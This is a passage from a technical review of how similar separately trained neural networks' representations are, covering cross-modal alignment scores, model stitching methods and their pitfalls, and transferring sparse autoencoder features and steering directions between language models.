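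*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. It compares 21 language models with the image model DINOv3 and correlates the neighbour score with accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia data and 0.66 on DOCCI, a dataset with long, careful human-written descriptions. It was still 0.59 after another model had shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length. This suggests that the captions' accuracy and informativeness matter more than their length.

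The result restores the trend for some abilities. Accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, correlated with the neighbour score at 0.73, but accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K did not correlate significantly with it. Many of the 21 models belong to the same few families, so they are not 21 independent observations.

Herbst and colleagues report that on DOCCI and another set of human captions, the best pairs of separately trained image and language models scored just above 0.3. Pairs of models from the same modality scored about 0.5. CLIP, which learns from matching pictures and captions, scored 0.29 on DOCCI, and a newer model of this kind, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, scored 0.45. So separately trained image and language models can agree about as well as some models trained to agree, but much less than two models of the same modality.

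The agreement was also concentrated in a small part of each representation. In the language models, about 100 principal directions out of 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions preserved most of it. Herbst and colleagues used collections of at most 1,024 examples, so their results don't resolve the objection about larger collections.

### Shared attributes as an explanation

If separately trained models agree on neighbours but not on distances, one would like to know why. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that every model stores the same attributes of an input as a sum of directions:

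representation = Σ (strength of attribute i) × (direction of attribute i) + noise.

An input has the same attributes whichever model represents it, but each model represents them with its own strengths, directions and noise. If the directions are nearly orthogonal and the noise is small, the dot product of two representations depends mainly on how many attributes the inputs share. The same inputs are then close together in different models, though the exact distances vary with the strengths.

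Several of their experiments fit this account. Features from sparse autoencoders trained on different models often agreed better across modalities than the original representations did. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as expected if rare words have noisier representations. Subtracting each model's mean and normalizing the vectors also consistently raised agreement.

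Bangachev and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the effect of width. In wider models, the directions in the autoencoders' dictionaries were closer to orthogonal, which should reduce interference between attributes and could explain a real increase in similarity. Shuffled pairs are still necessary, because unrelated representations also score higher on CKA when they are wider.

Shared attributes alone would not produce a good linear map if there were more attributes than dimensions. Suppose m uncorrelated attributes of equal variance have random directions in a space of width d, chosen independently in each model. The best linear map between the models then has an R-squared of about d/m, which is about 0.06 for 16,000 attributes and a width of 1,000. For a linear map to fit well, the two models must also arrange the attributes in similar ways, or a few strong attributes must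 account for most of the variance. A good fit between wide, separately trained models is therefore evidence of more than a shared list of attributes.

Conversely, a good translation doesn't show that individual features match. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, trained sparse autoencoders either to translate between two models' representations or to use the same features for the same input. Autoencoders that did well at one did not reliably do well at the other. They also tried to align real embeddings by matching only the overall distributions, without information about which inputs belonged together. This failed to match individual inputs, but pairing as little as 1% of the data fixed the problem.

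### A theorem for separate modalities

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) replaces the idealized contrastive model with joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a family that includes LeJEPA. JEPAs learn to give similar embeddings to the two members of a pair.

Suppose the world has finitely many states z, each modality turns every state into a distinct observation, and the training pairs come from related states. If the image model and the text model draw their pairs from the same distribution over states, they solve the same problem with different labels for the states. If the solution is also unique up to rotation, a single rotation turns the image embeddings into the text embeddings.

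Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for models whose embeddings have unit variance and no correlations. Let p(z) be the probability of a state and π(z, z′) that of a training pair. The best embedding of width k then consists of the leading k eigenvectors (after the constant one, and up to a rescaling by p) of the matrix K with entries

π(z, z′) / √(p(z)p(z′)),

provided that there is a gap δ between the k-th eigenvalue and the next. If the modalities use somewhat different pairs, with matrices K₁ and K₂, the root-mean-square distance between their embeddings after the best rotation is at most

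(2√2/δ) · ‖K₁ − K₂‖,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With a gap of 0.1 and a difference of 0.01, the distance is at most 0.28. Embeddings of width ten have a typical length of about 3.2, so this would be a close match.

Under the theorem, the choice of training pairs is decisive. Two captions of the same picture share the scene but not the wording, while two fragments of one caption share both. A model trained on fragments may therefore use some dimensions for wording, which no image model represents. Balestriero and LeCun argue less formally that next-token prediction has the same weakness, because a text and its continuation share an author and a style. They also show that next-token prediction determines the embedding at best up to an invertible matrix, which agrees with the last-layer theorem.

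To test this, they trained text models of the same size on captions of photographs from Flickr. They fitted a rotation between each text model and the image model DINOv2 on 1,014 picture-caption pairs, then used it to find the right caption for each of 1,000 new pictures. Random guessing succeeds 0.1% of the time.

| Text model | Right caption ranked first |
|---|---|
| JEPA, two captions of one picture | 24.6% |
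| JEPA, two fragments of one caption | 13.3% |
| Next-token prediction on the same captions | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model | 13.5% |
| CLIP's text encoder | 32.0% |

This is stronger evidence for a linear relation between modalities than a neighbour score, because it tests a restricted map on new examples. With another image model, an untrained text model performed at chance. But finding the right caption among 1,000 doesn't require the map to reproduce every detail of the representation.

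Larger training sets also increased alignment. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on descriptions of 940 million web images, reached a neighbour score of 0.184 on the original Wikipedia benchmark, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which has 660 times as many parameters. On the same descriptions, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training examples to match the JEPA's alignment.

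The comparison with Qwen is uneven. The text JEPA learned partly from a vision model's output, since an image-captioning model wrote two of the three descriptions of each web image. Its training data also identified which descriptions belonged to the same image. The theorem assumes that a caption fully determines the scene, which real captions don't do. Because the Wikipedia benchmark has only 1,024 pairs, the higher score doesn't show whether better training pairs would also produce the fine-grained agreement that Koepke and colleagues failed to find.

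## What model stitching tests

A linear map can predict most of model B's activations from model A's and still miss the directions that B depends on. Model stitching checks for this by feeding the mapped activations into B's later layers and measuring how well the combined network performs. Experiments have shown that stitching can succeed between networks that rely on entirely different information, although for several years researchers took a good result as evidence that two networks had learned similar representations.

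### The procedure

To stitch A into B, one cuts both networks at a hidden layer and keeps the lower part of A (the sender) and the upper part of B (the receiver). The weights of both parts stay frozen. A small map T, the stitch, connects them. If R_B stands for the upper part of B, the stitched network computes

R_B(T(h_A(x))).

Model stitching fits only T, then compares the stitched network's accuracy on new inputs with B's. The increase in error is the stitching penalty.

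The stitch is usually an affine map. Image networks keep a separate vector for each position in the picture, and the stitch applies the same matrix and constant vector at every position. In a transformer, it does this for every token. A stitch between two layers with 64 channels each has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 trainable parameters. Researchers keep the stitch this simple because a more powerful one could learn the task by itself.

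There are two common ways to fit T. Task-loss matching trains T by gradient descent so that the stitched network outputs the true label or B's own prediction. Direct matching makes T(h_A(x)) as close as possible to h_B(x), B's activation for the same input. This is the same regression as in the earlier comparisons, and B's upper layers are used only to evaluate the result.

Suppose the receiver's hidden layer has two coordinates. The first, s, is near 1 for cats and near −1 for dogs, and the upper layers use s and −s as the logits for the two classes. The second records the picture's brightness, which the upper layers ignore. Direct matching fits both coordinates. Task-loss matching depends only on s, and it can lower the loss further by sending cats to s = 10, a value the receiver never produces itself.

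### Early evidence for similar representations

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. The receiver was AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and the senders were three networks of similar design. One was trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scene photographs), and one on both. Lenc and Vedaldi trained the stitching layers on the task loss. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures that each stitched network misclassified. AlexNet alone misclassified 43%.

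| Convolutional layer | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on Places | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| 3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| 4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

Without a stitch, the error was above 99%, as expected if the networks arrange their channels differently. With one, the first two layers were almost interchangeable, whatever data the sending network was trained on. The fifth layer of the Places network worked much worse, and Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that later layers are more specific to their task.

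In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used the method to ask whether all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, in several designs, including residual networks (ResNets) and a vision transformer. Task-loss stitches worked at every layer, with a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points.

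Bansal and colleagues also stitched networks trained on ImageNet without labels into a network trained with labels, and the penalty stayed within about 5 points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the penalty never exceeded 3 points. They inferred that the two representations differ mainly in directions that don't matter for classification.

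Even a network that had learned only to tell animals from objects could supply the first half of the layers for a network that distinguishes all ten classes. When the sender had learned from more pictures than the receiver (25,000 against 10,000), the stitched network also did better than the receiver alone.

To check that the stitch was not learning the task by itself, they stitched an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high at later layers but low at the first few. A good stitch at the first few layers is therefore not evidence of shared learning, because a random early layer still keeps most of the information in the picture, and the receiver has many layers left to process it. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes stitching from a random network to measure unwanted learning by the stitch.

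In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) compared stitches trained on the task loss with stitches fitted by direct matching. They used a ten-layer network, Tiny-10, and a ResNet-20, both trained on CIFAR-10, and an Inception network trained to recognise 40 facial attributes. The two networks in each pair differed only in their random initialisation. In ResNet-20, task-loss stitches nearly matched the receiver's accuracy at most layers and still reached 80% of it at the worst layer. Direct matching worked well at many layers but failed badly at several others.

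A further experiment at the third layer of Tiny-10 started with the linear map that best matched the receiver's activations directly, then trained it on the task loss. As the stitched network's predictions improved, the R-squared between the mapped activations and the receiver's own fell. Some decline was inevitable because training started from the highest possible R-squared. But the improvement in predictions shows that the closest copy of the receiver's activations isn't the most useful input for its later layers.

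They found the same mismatch when they limited the stitch to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Task-loss matching did better than keeping the directions that explain the most variance. They also stitched a network to itself and trained the stitch to lower the CKA between its input and output. Accuracy hardly changed, but CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 after stitching separately trained ResNets.

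### High similarity between distant layers

If stitching measures similarity, a layer should fit best into the corresponding layer of another network. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model Stitching*. They took 16 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and stitched every layer of each network into every layer of every other. Accuracy was high whenever the sending layer was at the same relative depth as the receiving layer or deeper, even if the two were far apart. Accuracy was lower when an earlier layer was stitched into a later one.

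Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. The later layers might retain far more information about the image than researchers had assumed, or the stitch might give the receiver an unnatural input that happens to produce the right answer. If the second were right, stitches trained on task loss should produce activations much further from the receiver's own than direct matching does. These activations were usually further, but by less than the team had expected, so the test was inconclusive.

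Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for unnatural inputs. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViTs) on CIFAR-10, then looked for the layer most similar to each layer. Within the same network, this should be the layer itself, and in another network of the same design, it should be the corresponding layer. The table shows how often the expected layer scored as most similar under each measure, in percent. I added the rates for random guessing among the ResNet's 8 blocks and the ViT's 12.

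| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, ViT | Other network, ResNet | Other network, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, accuracy | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Direct matching, distance between activations | 100 | 100 | 93 | 25 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |
| Random guessing | 12.5 | 8 | 12.5 | 8 |

Under task-loss matching, many layers of a network thus seemed more similar to some other layer than to themselves. The low scores exaggerate the problem a little, because tiny differences decide which layer ranks first when most stitches reach nearly full accuracy. But the near-ties are also a problem, because they include layers at opposite ends of the network.

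Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the layer's normal activations on CIFAR-10 from its activations on unrelated pictures. In most cases, the detector could distinguish the output of a task-loss stitch from normal activations almost perfectly, even though the stitched network classified the pictures well. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where training started from the identity map and didn't need to change it.

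With direct matching, by contrast, the mapped activations looked normal to the detector when the stitched network was accurate. A separate test checked whether a similarity measure tracks differences in how accurately a linear probe can read the labels from two representations. Direct matching also did well on this test, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 across three datasets and two designs.

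These results support direct matching as the better measure for comparing layers within one ResNet or between two. The case is weaker for separately trained ViTs, where the accuracy of a directly matched stitch identified the corresponding layer only 12% of the time, hardly more often than guessing.

### Stitching colour into shape

An abnormal activation might still carry the right information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, therefore tested networks that they had trained to use different information. They placed handwritten digits from MNIST on coloured backgrounds and made several versions of the dataset:

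- **Correlated.** Each digit always has the same background colour, for example red for 0 and green for 1.
- **Digit.** The background colour is random, and the label is the digit.
- **Colour.** The digit is random, and the label is the colour.
- **Colour-Only.** The picture shows a plain colour without a digit, and the label is the colour.

A network trained on any of these versions can classify the Correlated pictures with over 98% accuracy, but the Digit network has to use shape and the Colour network has to use colour. Smith and colleagues stitched the Colour network into the Digit network, and trained and tested the stitch on Correlated pictures. At each of the five layers they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the Digit network alone. By the usual standard, the two networks would count as having compatible representations at all five layers.

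The Colour network may still carry information about shape, even though its task doesn't require it, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether. The receiver was a network trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST, which classified digits with 99.0% accuracy. The sender was a Colour-Only network, and they trained and tested the stitch on plain coloured pictures. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer, and it could not have used shape information because the pictures contained none.

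They then replaced the sender with random noise. For each class, they drew one random vector and added smaller random variations to make 6,000 examples. A stitch from these vectors into the Digit network also matched the receiver's accuracy.

The same approach often worked with larger networks. The table shows accuracy in percent for ResNet-50 networks, with the stitch placed before different blocks. The Stylized network was trained on ImageNet pictures altered so that local texture no longer indicates the class, which forces the network to rely more on shape.

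| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 3 | Block 5 | Final classifier | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58 | 62 | 70 | 74 | 60 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 11 | 18 | 45 | 49 | 76 |
| ImageNet (ten classes) into birdsong | 15 | 25 | 76 | 88 | 78 |
| Random clusters into ImageNet | 5 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 76 |

The last column shows the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except for the Stylized receiver, where it shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. In the birdsong row, the receiver was trained to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms of their songs.

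Not every stitch worked. With the Stylized network as sender, the stitched network never came close to the ImageNet receiver's accuracy, and the birdsong stitch exceeded its receiver only at the final classifier. Smith and colleagues suggest that the Stylized network doesn't separate its own classes well enough. It classifies only 56% of its own pictures correctly, and the stitched network can hardly do better than its sender.

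The experiments without digits depart from the original method because the receiver never learned the task used to test the stitch. They show what a stitch can do, but not how often it does this between networks trained on the same photographs. The experiment with the Colour and Digit networks is harder to dismiss because both networks can solve the task used to compare them, and someone who had only the Correlated pictures would have no reason to suspect a problem.

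### How the wrong information can work

Smith and colleagues think these stitches succeed because the sender's representations form well-separated clusters, one per class. When they increased the noise around the random clusters, accuracy fell.

The algebra of affine maps supports this explanation. If the centres of ten clusters span nine dimensions, an affine map can send them to any ten points in the receiver's space. The stitch then needs only ten activations that the receiver classifies correctly, one for each label. It can send the red cluster to an activation that the receiver classifies as a 0, although nothing in the picture looks like a 0. This also explains why late layers, which have the clearest clusters, can be stitched into early ones.

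If this is right, a stitch should also be able to assign the clusters to the wrong labels. Smith and colleagues tested this by stitching a digit classifier to itself and shifting all the labels by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to come out as an 8. At the later layers, the stitched network was about as accurate as the original, even though the stitch matched each digit's representation with that of a different digit.

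At the last layer, we can say exactly what task-loss stitching measures. With an affine stitch T f_A(x) + b, the difference between the logits of labels y and y₀ is

(g_B(y) − g_B(y₀))·(T f_A(x) + b).

If there are K labels and the receiver's K − 1 unembedding differences are linearly independent, then for any affine function from f_A(x) to the K − 1 logit differences, some T and b make the stitched network compute it. The stitched network can therefore do exactly what a linear probe trained on A's embeddings can do, and B adds nothing. The 88% in the birdsong row shows only that a linear classifier can distinguish ten ImageNet classes using the embeddings of a network trained on ImageNet. A language model has more tokens than dimensions, so its unembeddings do restrict the possible outputs.

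The control with an untrained sender doesn't reveal this problem, because the deep layers of an untrained network lack the clear class clusters found in a network that has learned the wrong cue. The stitch therefore fails on the untrained network, as it should.

### What the loss of a stitched network measures

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, describe stitching in terms of usable information, meaning information that a limited set of predictors can extract. Their predictors are the receiver's upper layers, applied either to its own representation or to the sender's after a stitch. The usable information about the labels that B's representation adds to A's is then

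max(0, loss of the best stitched network − loss of B).

A penalty of zero means these predictors gain nothing from access to B's representation. The result depends on the task's labels and the class of permitted stitching maps, as well as on the two networks.

Almudévar and Ortega also argue that stitching has to be tested in both directions. A layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself is the required map, but the output may have lost information needed to replace the input. In their comparison of 12,459 pairs of layers from image classifiers, the two directions often gave very different accuracies. Representations that could be reconstructed from each other almost perfectly could also be stitched successfully, but so could many that couldn't be reconstructed this well.

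However, successful stitching in both directions doesn't rule out that the networks use different cues. On the Correlated pictures, colour and shape each determine the label completely, so either can replace the other. Smith and colleagues found that stitches from the Digit network into the Colour network were also more accurate than the receiver at some layers. This is a problem for the idea that a gain in accuracy shows the sender has the better representation, since each network's representation would then be better than the other's.

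Almudévar and Ortega make a stronger claim for stitches of unlimited flexibility. They say that if the receiver's upper layers are optimal, a perfect stitch shows that A's representation contains all the information about the label that B's does. I don't think this is correct. Suppose that each network stores a guess at a yes-or-no label, that each guess is right 90% of the time, and that the errors are independent. Passing one network's guess to the other's upper layers doesn't increase the loss in either direction. But the guesses differ for 18% of inputs, and when they agree they are right almost 99% of the time. Each representation therefore contains information about the label that the other lacks. Equal loss shows only that two representations are equally useful for the task, not that they contain the same information about the label.

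### Whether direct matching solves the problem

Direct matching prevents the stitch from producing arbitrary activations, but it can't distinguish two cues that always occur together. Suppose every round digit is on a red background and every straight digit is on a green one. Let c be 1 for red and −1 for green, and let s be 1 for round and −1 for straight. Then c equals s for every picture, so a direct match from a network that stores c to one that stores s has an R-squared of 1, even on held-out pictures.

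Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found the same weakness in trained networks. They added coloured pixels to CIFAR-10 pictures, with the colour indicating the class. A network trained on these pictures relied on the added pixels and did little better than chance without them. When they stitched it into a network trained on the ordinary pictures, the deep layers appeared highly similar under every fitting method they tried, including direct matching.

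One proposal is to change the pictures used to fit the stitch. For each training picture x, random noise is adjusted until the sender's representation of it is almost the same as for x. The resulting picture x′ may look nothing like x. The stitch is then fitted on these new pictures, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target, and tested on ordinary pictures.

If both networks rely on the same cues, the receiver should also respond to x′ much as it does to x, and the stitch should work. But if the sender uses only the coloured pixels, x′ needs to contain only those, and the receiver may respond to it differently. The true label can't be the target, because the sender represents x′ and x almost identically and the stitch would learn the same map as before.

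With this method, measured similarity to the network that relied on the pixels quickly fell to chance level as the stitch moved to deeper layers. The method also greatly reduced a related problem, in which an ordinary stitch learned to use coloured pixels that neither network had seen in training.

A low score is harder to interpret. The new pictures are unlike anything in the training data, and two networks could process photographs the same way but respond differently to such pictures. Even two ordinary networks with different random starts scored lower than a network stitched to itself. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent measure of true similarity exists to settle which score is right.

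### What one can conclude from a stitch

A successful task-loss stitch shows that A's representation contains enough information for the task, in a form that an affine map can pass on to B's later layers. The two networks may still represent different variables or use the same variables differently.

The identifiability theorems are more relevant to direct matching than to task-loss stitching. Equal predictions can guarantee a direct match at the last layer, but not at a hidden layer. In the earlier example, where the hidden layers store (a, b) and (a, b + 2|a|), a task-loss stitch works perfectly if the labels depend only on a, but a direct match reproduces the second coordinate poorly. Direct matching is therefore the more informative test at a hidden layer, if the stitched network also performs well and the map works on new data.

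There are still good reasons to measure performance. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, while a stitch can discard them. A penalty of 3 percentage points is also easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8. Hernandez and colleagues, who discovered the matches between distant layers, still prefer to compare representations by what a network can do with them. These arguments support using stitching to test whether two parts are interchangeable, which doesn't depend on why the exchange works.

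Balogh and Jelasity add that task-loss stitching can still be used to show that two representations are not interchangeable. If even a stitch trained to exploit the receiver fails, the sender probably lacks something the receiver needs. But the stitch can also fail because training didn't find a good one. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training got stuck for some stitches that started from random values, and that starting from the best direct match gave more reliable results.

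To check for a suspected cue, one can fit the stitch on the ordinary data and test it on inputs where the cues disagree, such as a 7 on the background colour that went with 3s during fitting. If the stitched network classifies the 7 as a 3, the stitch has passed on colour instead of shape. This check is simpler than generating new pictures.

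## Carrying sparse autoencoder features between models

A linear map takes one model's whole representation space to another's without singling out any directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives particular directions as candidate features. Carrying SAE features through the map could therefore show that the two models share individual features as well as a space, but only if there is just one good set of features to find.

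### How sparsity can fix the axes

An SAE computes a list of feature activations z from a representation h and then rebuilds h from them:

z = σ(Eh + u), ĥ = Dz + v.

The encoder matrix E has one row per feature, and the decoder matrix D has one column per feature. The activation function σ sets most activations to zero. In a TopK SAE, it keeps only the k largest. Older SAEs use a ReLU and add a penalty on the sum of the activations. Training brings ĥ close to h.

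Suppose h has two dimensions and every input activates exactly one of two features whose directions are perpendicular, so every point lies on one of two lines through the origin. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the coordinates still describe the same points, but every input now has two nonzero coordinates. Only axes along the two lines give each input a single nonzero coordinate, so requiring one active feature per input determines the features up to order and scale. Unlike independent component analysis, this argument doesn't require the features to be statistically independent.

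Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a general version that allows more features than dimensions. They assume that h = Da, where at most k of the m entries of a are nonzero, and that two different values of a with at most k nonzero entries never give the same h (the spark condition). If the data contain enough examples of every combination of k features, then any other dictionary of m features that reproduces the data exactly, with at most k active at a time, equals D up to the order and scale of its columns.

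In one version of the theorem, k + 1 random examples of each combination of k active features are enough. With 16 features and three active at a time, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 examples suffice. With 16,384 features and 64 active, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. No dataset could cover them all, although the theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, not the minimum. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) shows that on the order of n log n examples are enough for n features, but it assumes random sparse activations and a dictionary that is a basis, with no more features than dimensions.

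If the conditions hold in model A, they also hold in any model B related to it by an exact, invertible linear map. If h_B = Mh_A and h_A = Da, then h_B = (MD)a. The activations a are the same, and MD satisfies the spark condition because M maps different vectors to different vectors. Perfect SAEs trained separately on the two models would then find the same features, and M would map each feature's direction in A to its direction in B.

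Real SAEs don't reconstruct their inputs perfectly, and nobody knows the right values of m and k for a language model. Training must also reach the best dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an assumption separate from the dictionary's uniqueness.

### Rewriting an SAE for a second model

To transfer SAEs, Chen and colleagues fit two affine maps between residual streams at the same time:

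h_B ≈ Ph_A + p, h_A ≈ Qh_B + q.

The loss is the sum of the squared errors of the two maps, A to B and B to A, and of the round trips starting from each model. This is a form of direct matching. The researchers pair a layer of the smaller model, A, with the layer of B that has the highest average canonical correlation with it.

To use A's SAE on a vector from B, one maps the vector to A, applies the SAE and maps the result back:

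P(Dσ(E(Qh_B + q) + u) + v) + p = (PD)σ((EQ)h_B + Eq + u) + (Pv + p).

The right-hand side is again an SAE, with encoder EQ and decoder PD. Each feature keeps its index. P maps the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction, and the transpose of Q maps the direction that detects it. If B is wider than A, the new features span at most as many dimensions as A has. When A is Gemma-2-2B and B is Gemma-2-9B, they span at most 2,304 of B's 3,584 dimensions.

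Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models. The models in each pair come from the same family and share a tokenizer. The table gives the next-token loss of each model alone and of the stitched models in both directions. The last two columns show how much variance the SAE leaves unexplained on A and, without further training, on B.

| A and B | A alone | B alone | A into B | B into A | Unexplained on A | Unexplained on B |
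|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 21% | 42% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the stitched model's performance. This fits the stitch from GPT-2 small to medium, whose loss is almost the same as GPT-2 small's. The other five stitches have a higher loss than either model alone, so the maps must also lose something that the upper layers need.

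Mapping A's representations to B and back raises the loss by less than 1%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two maps were trained to undo each other. A map into a wider space can preserve all the information in A's representations even if B doesn't use the directions they are mapped to in the way A does.

The transferred SAEs are not good enough to use as they are. Replacing B's representations with the transferred SAEs' reconstructions raises B's loss by 2.16 for Pythia, 0.96 for GPT-2 and 0.85 for Gemma. The original SAEs raise A's loss by 0.36, 0.08 and 0.50, respectively.

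Transferred SAEs are more useful as a starting point for training. Fitting the maps for the Pythia pair takes about 1% of the computation of a full SAE training run on the larger model. But the reported saving of 30–50% leaves out the computation used to train the smaller model's SAE, which is about two thirds of that for a full run on the larger model. The method therefore saves computation only if that SAE already exists or someone wants it anyway. The advantage also shrinks with longer training, since in the fitted curves the error falls more slowly from the transferred start than from a random one.

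### Semantic and structural features

To find out which features transfer well, Chen and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it was active in all versions of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. A feature for the last comma of a list would be structural.

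Chen and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by its direct effect on the next token's logit, then correlated this product between the original and the transferred SAE. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. The experiment doesn't test this directly, and the classification of features as structural or semantic depends on how well the rewritten sentences preserve the structure.

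A few features also kept their function. Two features from GPT-2 small write mostly to directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, as entropy neurons do, and both still did so after being carried over to GPT-2 medium. Two models could make the same predictions without this similarity, so these two probably share the mechanism because of their common architecture and training.

### Transferred probes and steering directions

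The same maps also transfer single directions, and researchers tested this on many more models in 2026. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M's residual stream for eight classification datasets, then applied them to representations mapped down from Pythia-160M. On average, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia-160M itself. They also trained probes on between one and 50 SAE features. Without retraining, these transferred well on most datasets but poorly on those about programming code and language. Retraining the probes on the same transferred features almost closed the gap.

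The steering directions were differences between the average representations of text in English and in another language, and were tested on 163 prompts. With a German direction carried over from Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B answered in German 83% of the time, compared with 85% for its own German direction. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%, and for Czech 0% and 55%. In French, however, the carried direction reached 69% and the model's own only 9%, so a model's own direction isn't always a good benchmark.

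Directions for languages that are common in web text transferred better than those for rarer languages. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on mostly English web text, which poorly covered the directions for rarer languages. Steering towards particular answer formats also transferred less well. The researchers suspect this is because the web text lacked the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

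### A labelled dictionary for other models

*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses one SAE as a reference for finding the same concepts in many models that have no SAE or labels of their own. The main reference, or atlas, is a public SAE with 16,384 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Each feature has an automatically generated description, such as one about chess terms.

They ran 500,000 text sequences through Gemma and the unlabelled model and recorded the highest activation of every feature and neuron in each sequence. Using one value per sequence avoids matching tokens between different tokenizers. They fitted several kinds of map, including linear regression and an orthogonal map, which generalizes rotation to spaces of different sizes. The table compares these two maps with a random baseline on other text.

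| Test | Orthogonal map | Linear regression | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the texts that activate one atlas feature (average precision, ten layers of six models) | 0.36–0.49 | 0.13–0.23 | 0.046 |
| Finding a described neuron in Llama-3.1-8B (mean reciprocal rank) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Steering Llama-3.1-8B at a single layer (percentage of the possible gain) | 27–55 | 3–7 | 2–7 |

In the steering test, the researchers translated ten concepts into directions and had a language model judge whether the generated text expressed them. Steering several layers at once raised the score to 85. These are good results for a method that needs no labelled examples from the second model. An unrestricted regression can fit its training data at least as closely as an orthogonal map, so a closer fit cannot explain the orthogonal map's advantage.

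The neuron test is easier than a score of 0.97 suggests. Puri and colleagues kept only 454 neurons whose descriptions had passed a check, and the random score of 0.015 is what we would expect if each search ranked only those 454 rather than the whole layer. Each search also combined the activations of many atlas features. The test with a single atlas feature scored much lower, though on a different measure. The results are therefore stronger evidence for a shared space to which labels can be attached than for shared individual features.

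### Similarity between feature dictionaries

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares SAEs that other people had trained on different models. It pairs each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlate most strongly with its own on the same text. It then compares the decoder directions of the paired features using SVCCA, which ignores linear differences between the two spaces.

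The score for layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. The score was computed from the decoder weights, whereas the pairs were chosen using activations, so the high score is not simply a result of the pairing. We would expect a high score if one linear map carried each feature's direction approximately to its partner's.

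Some groups of related features also matched. In one comparison of Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairs. But features for countries in two Gemma models scored 0.39, which was not significantly above the random score of 0.17.

Lan and colleagues removed feature pairs that responded to punctuation or similar tokens, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. Only about 10–30% of the pairs remained, and 7% in a comparison of two Llama models. Random pairing is a fair baseline for the pairs they kept, but it doesn't test whether the dropped features match. The models in each comparison also shared a tokenizer. The study is good evidence that two models can have a substantial set of matching features, but not that their dictionaries match as a whole.

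### Different seeds, different features

A mismatch between two models' dictionaries may come from how the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were trained rather than from the models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

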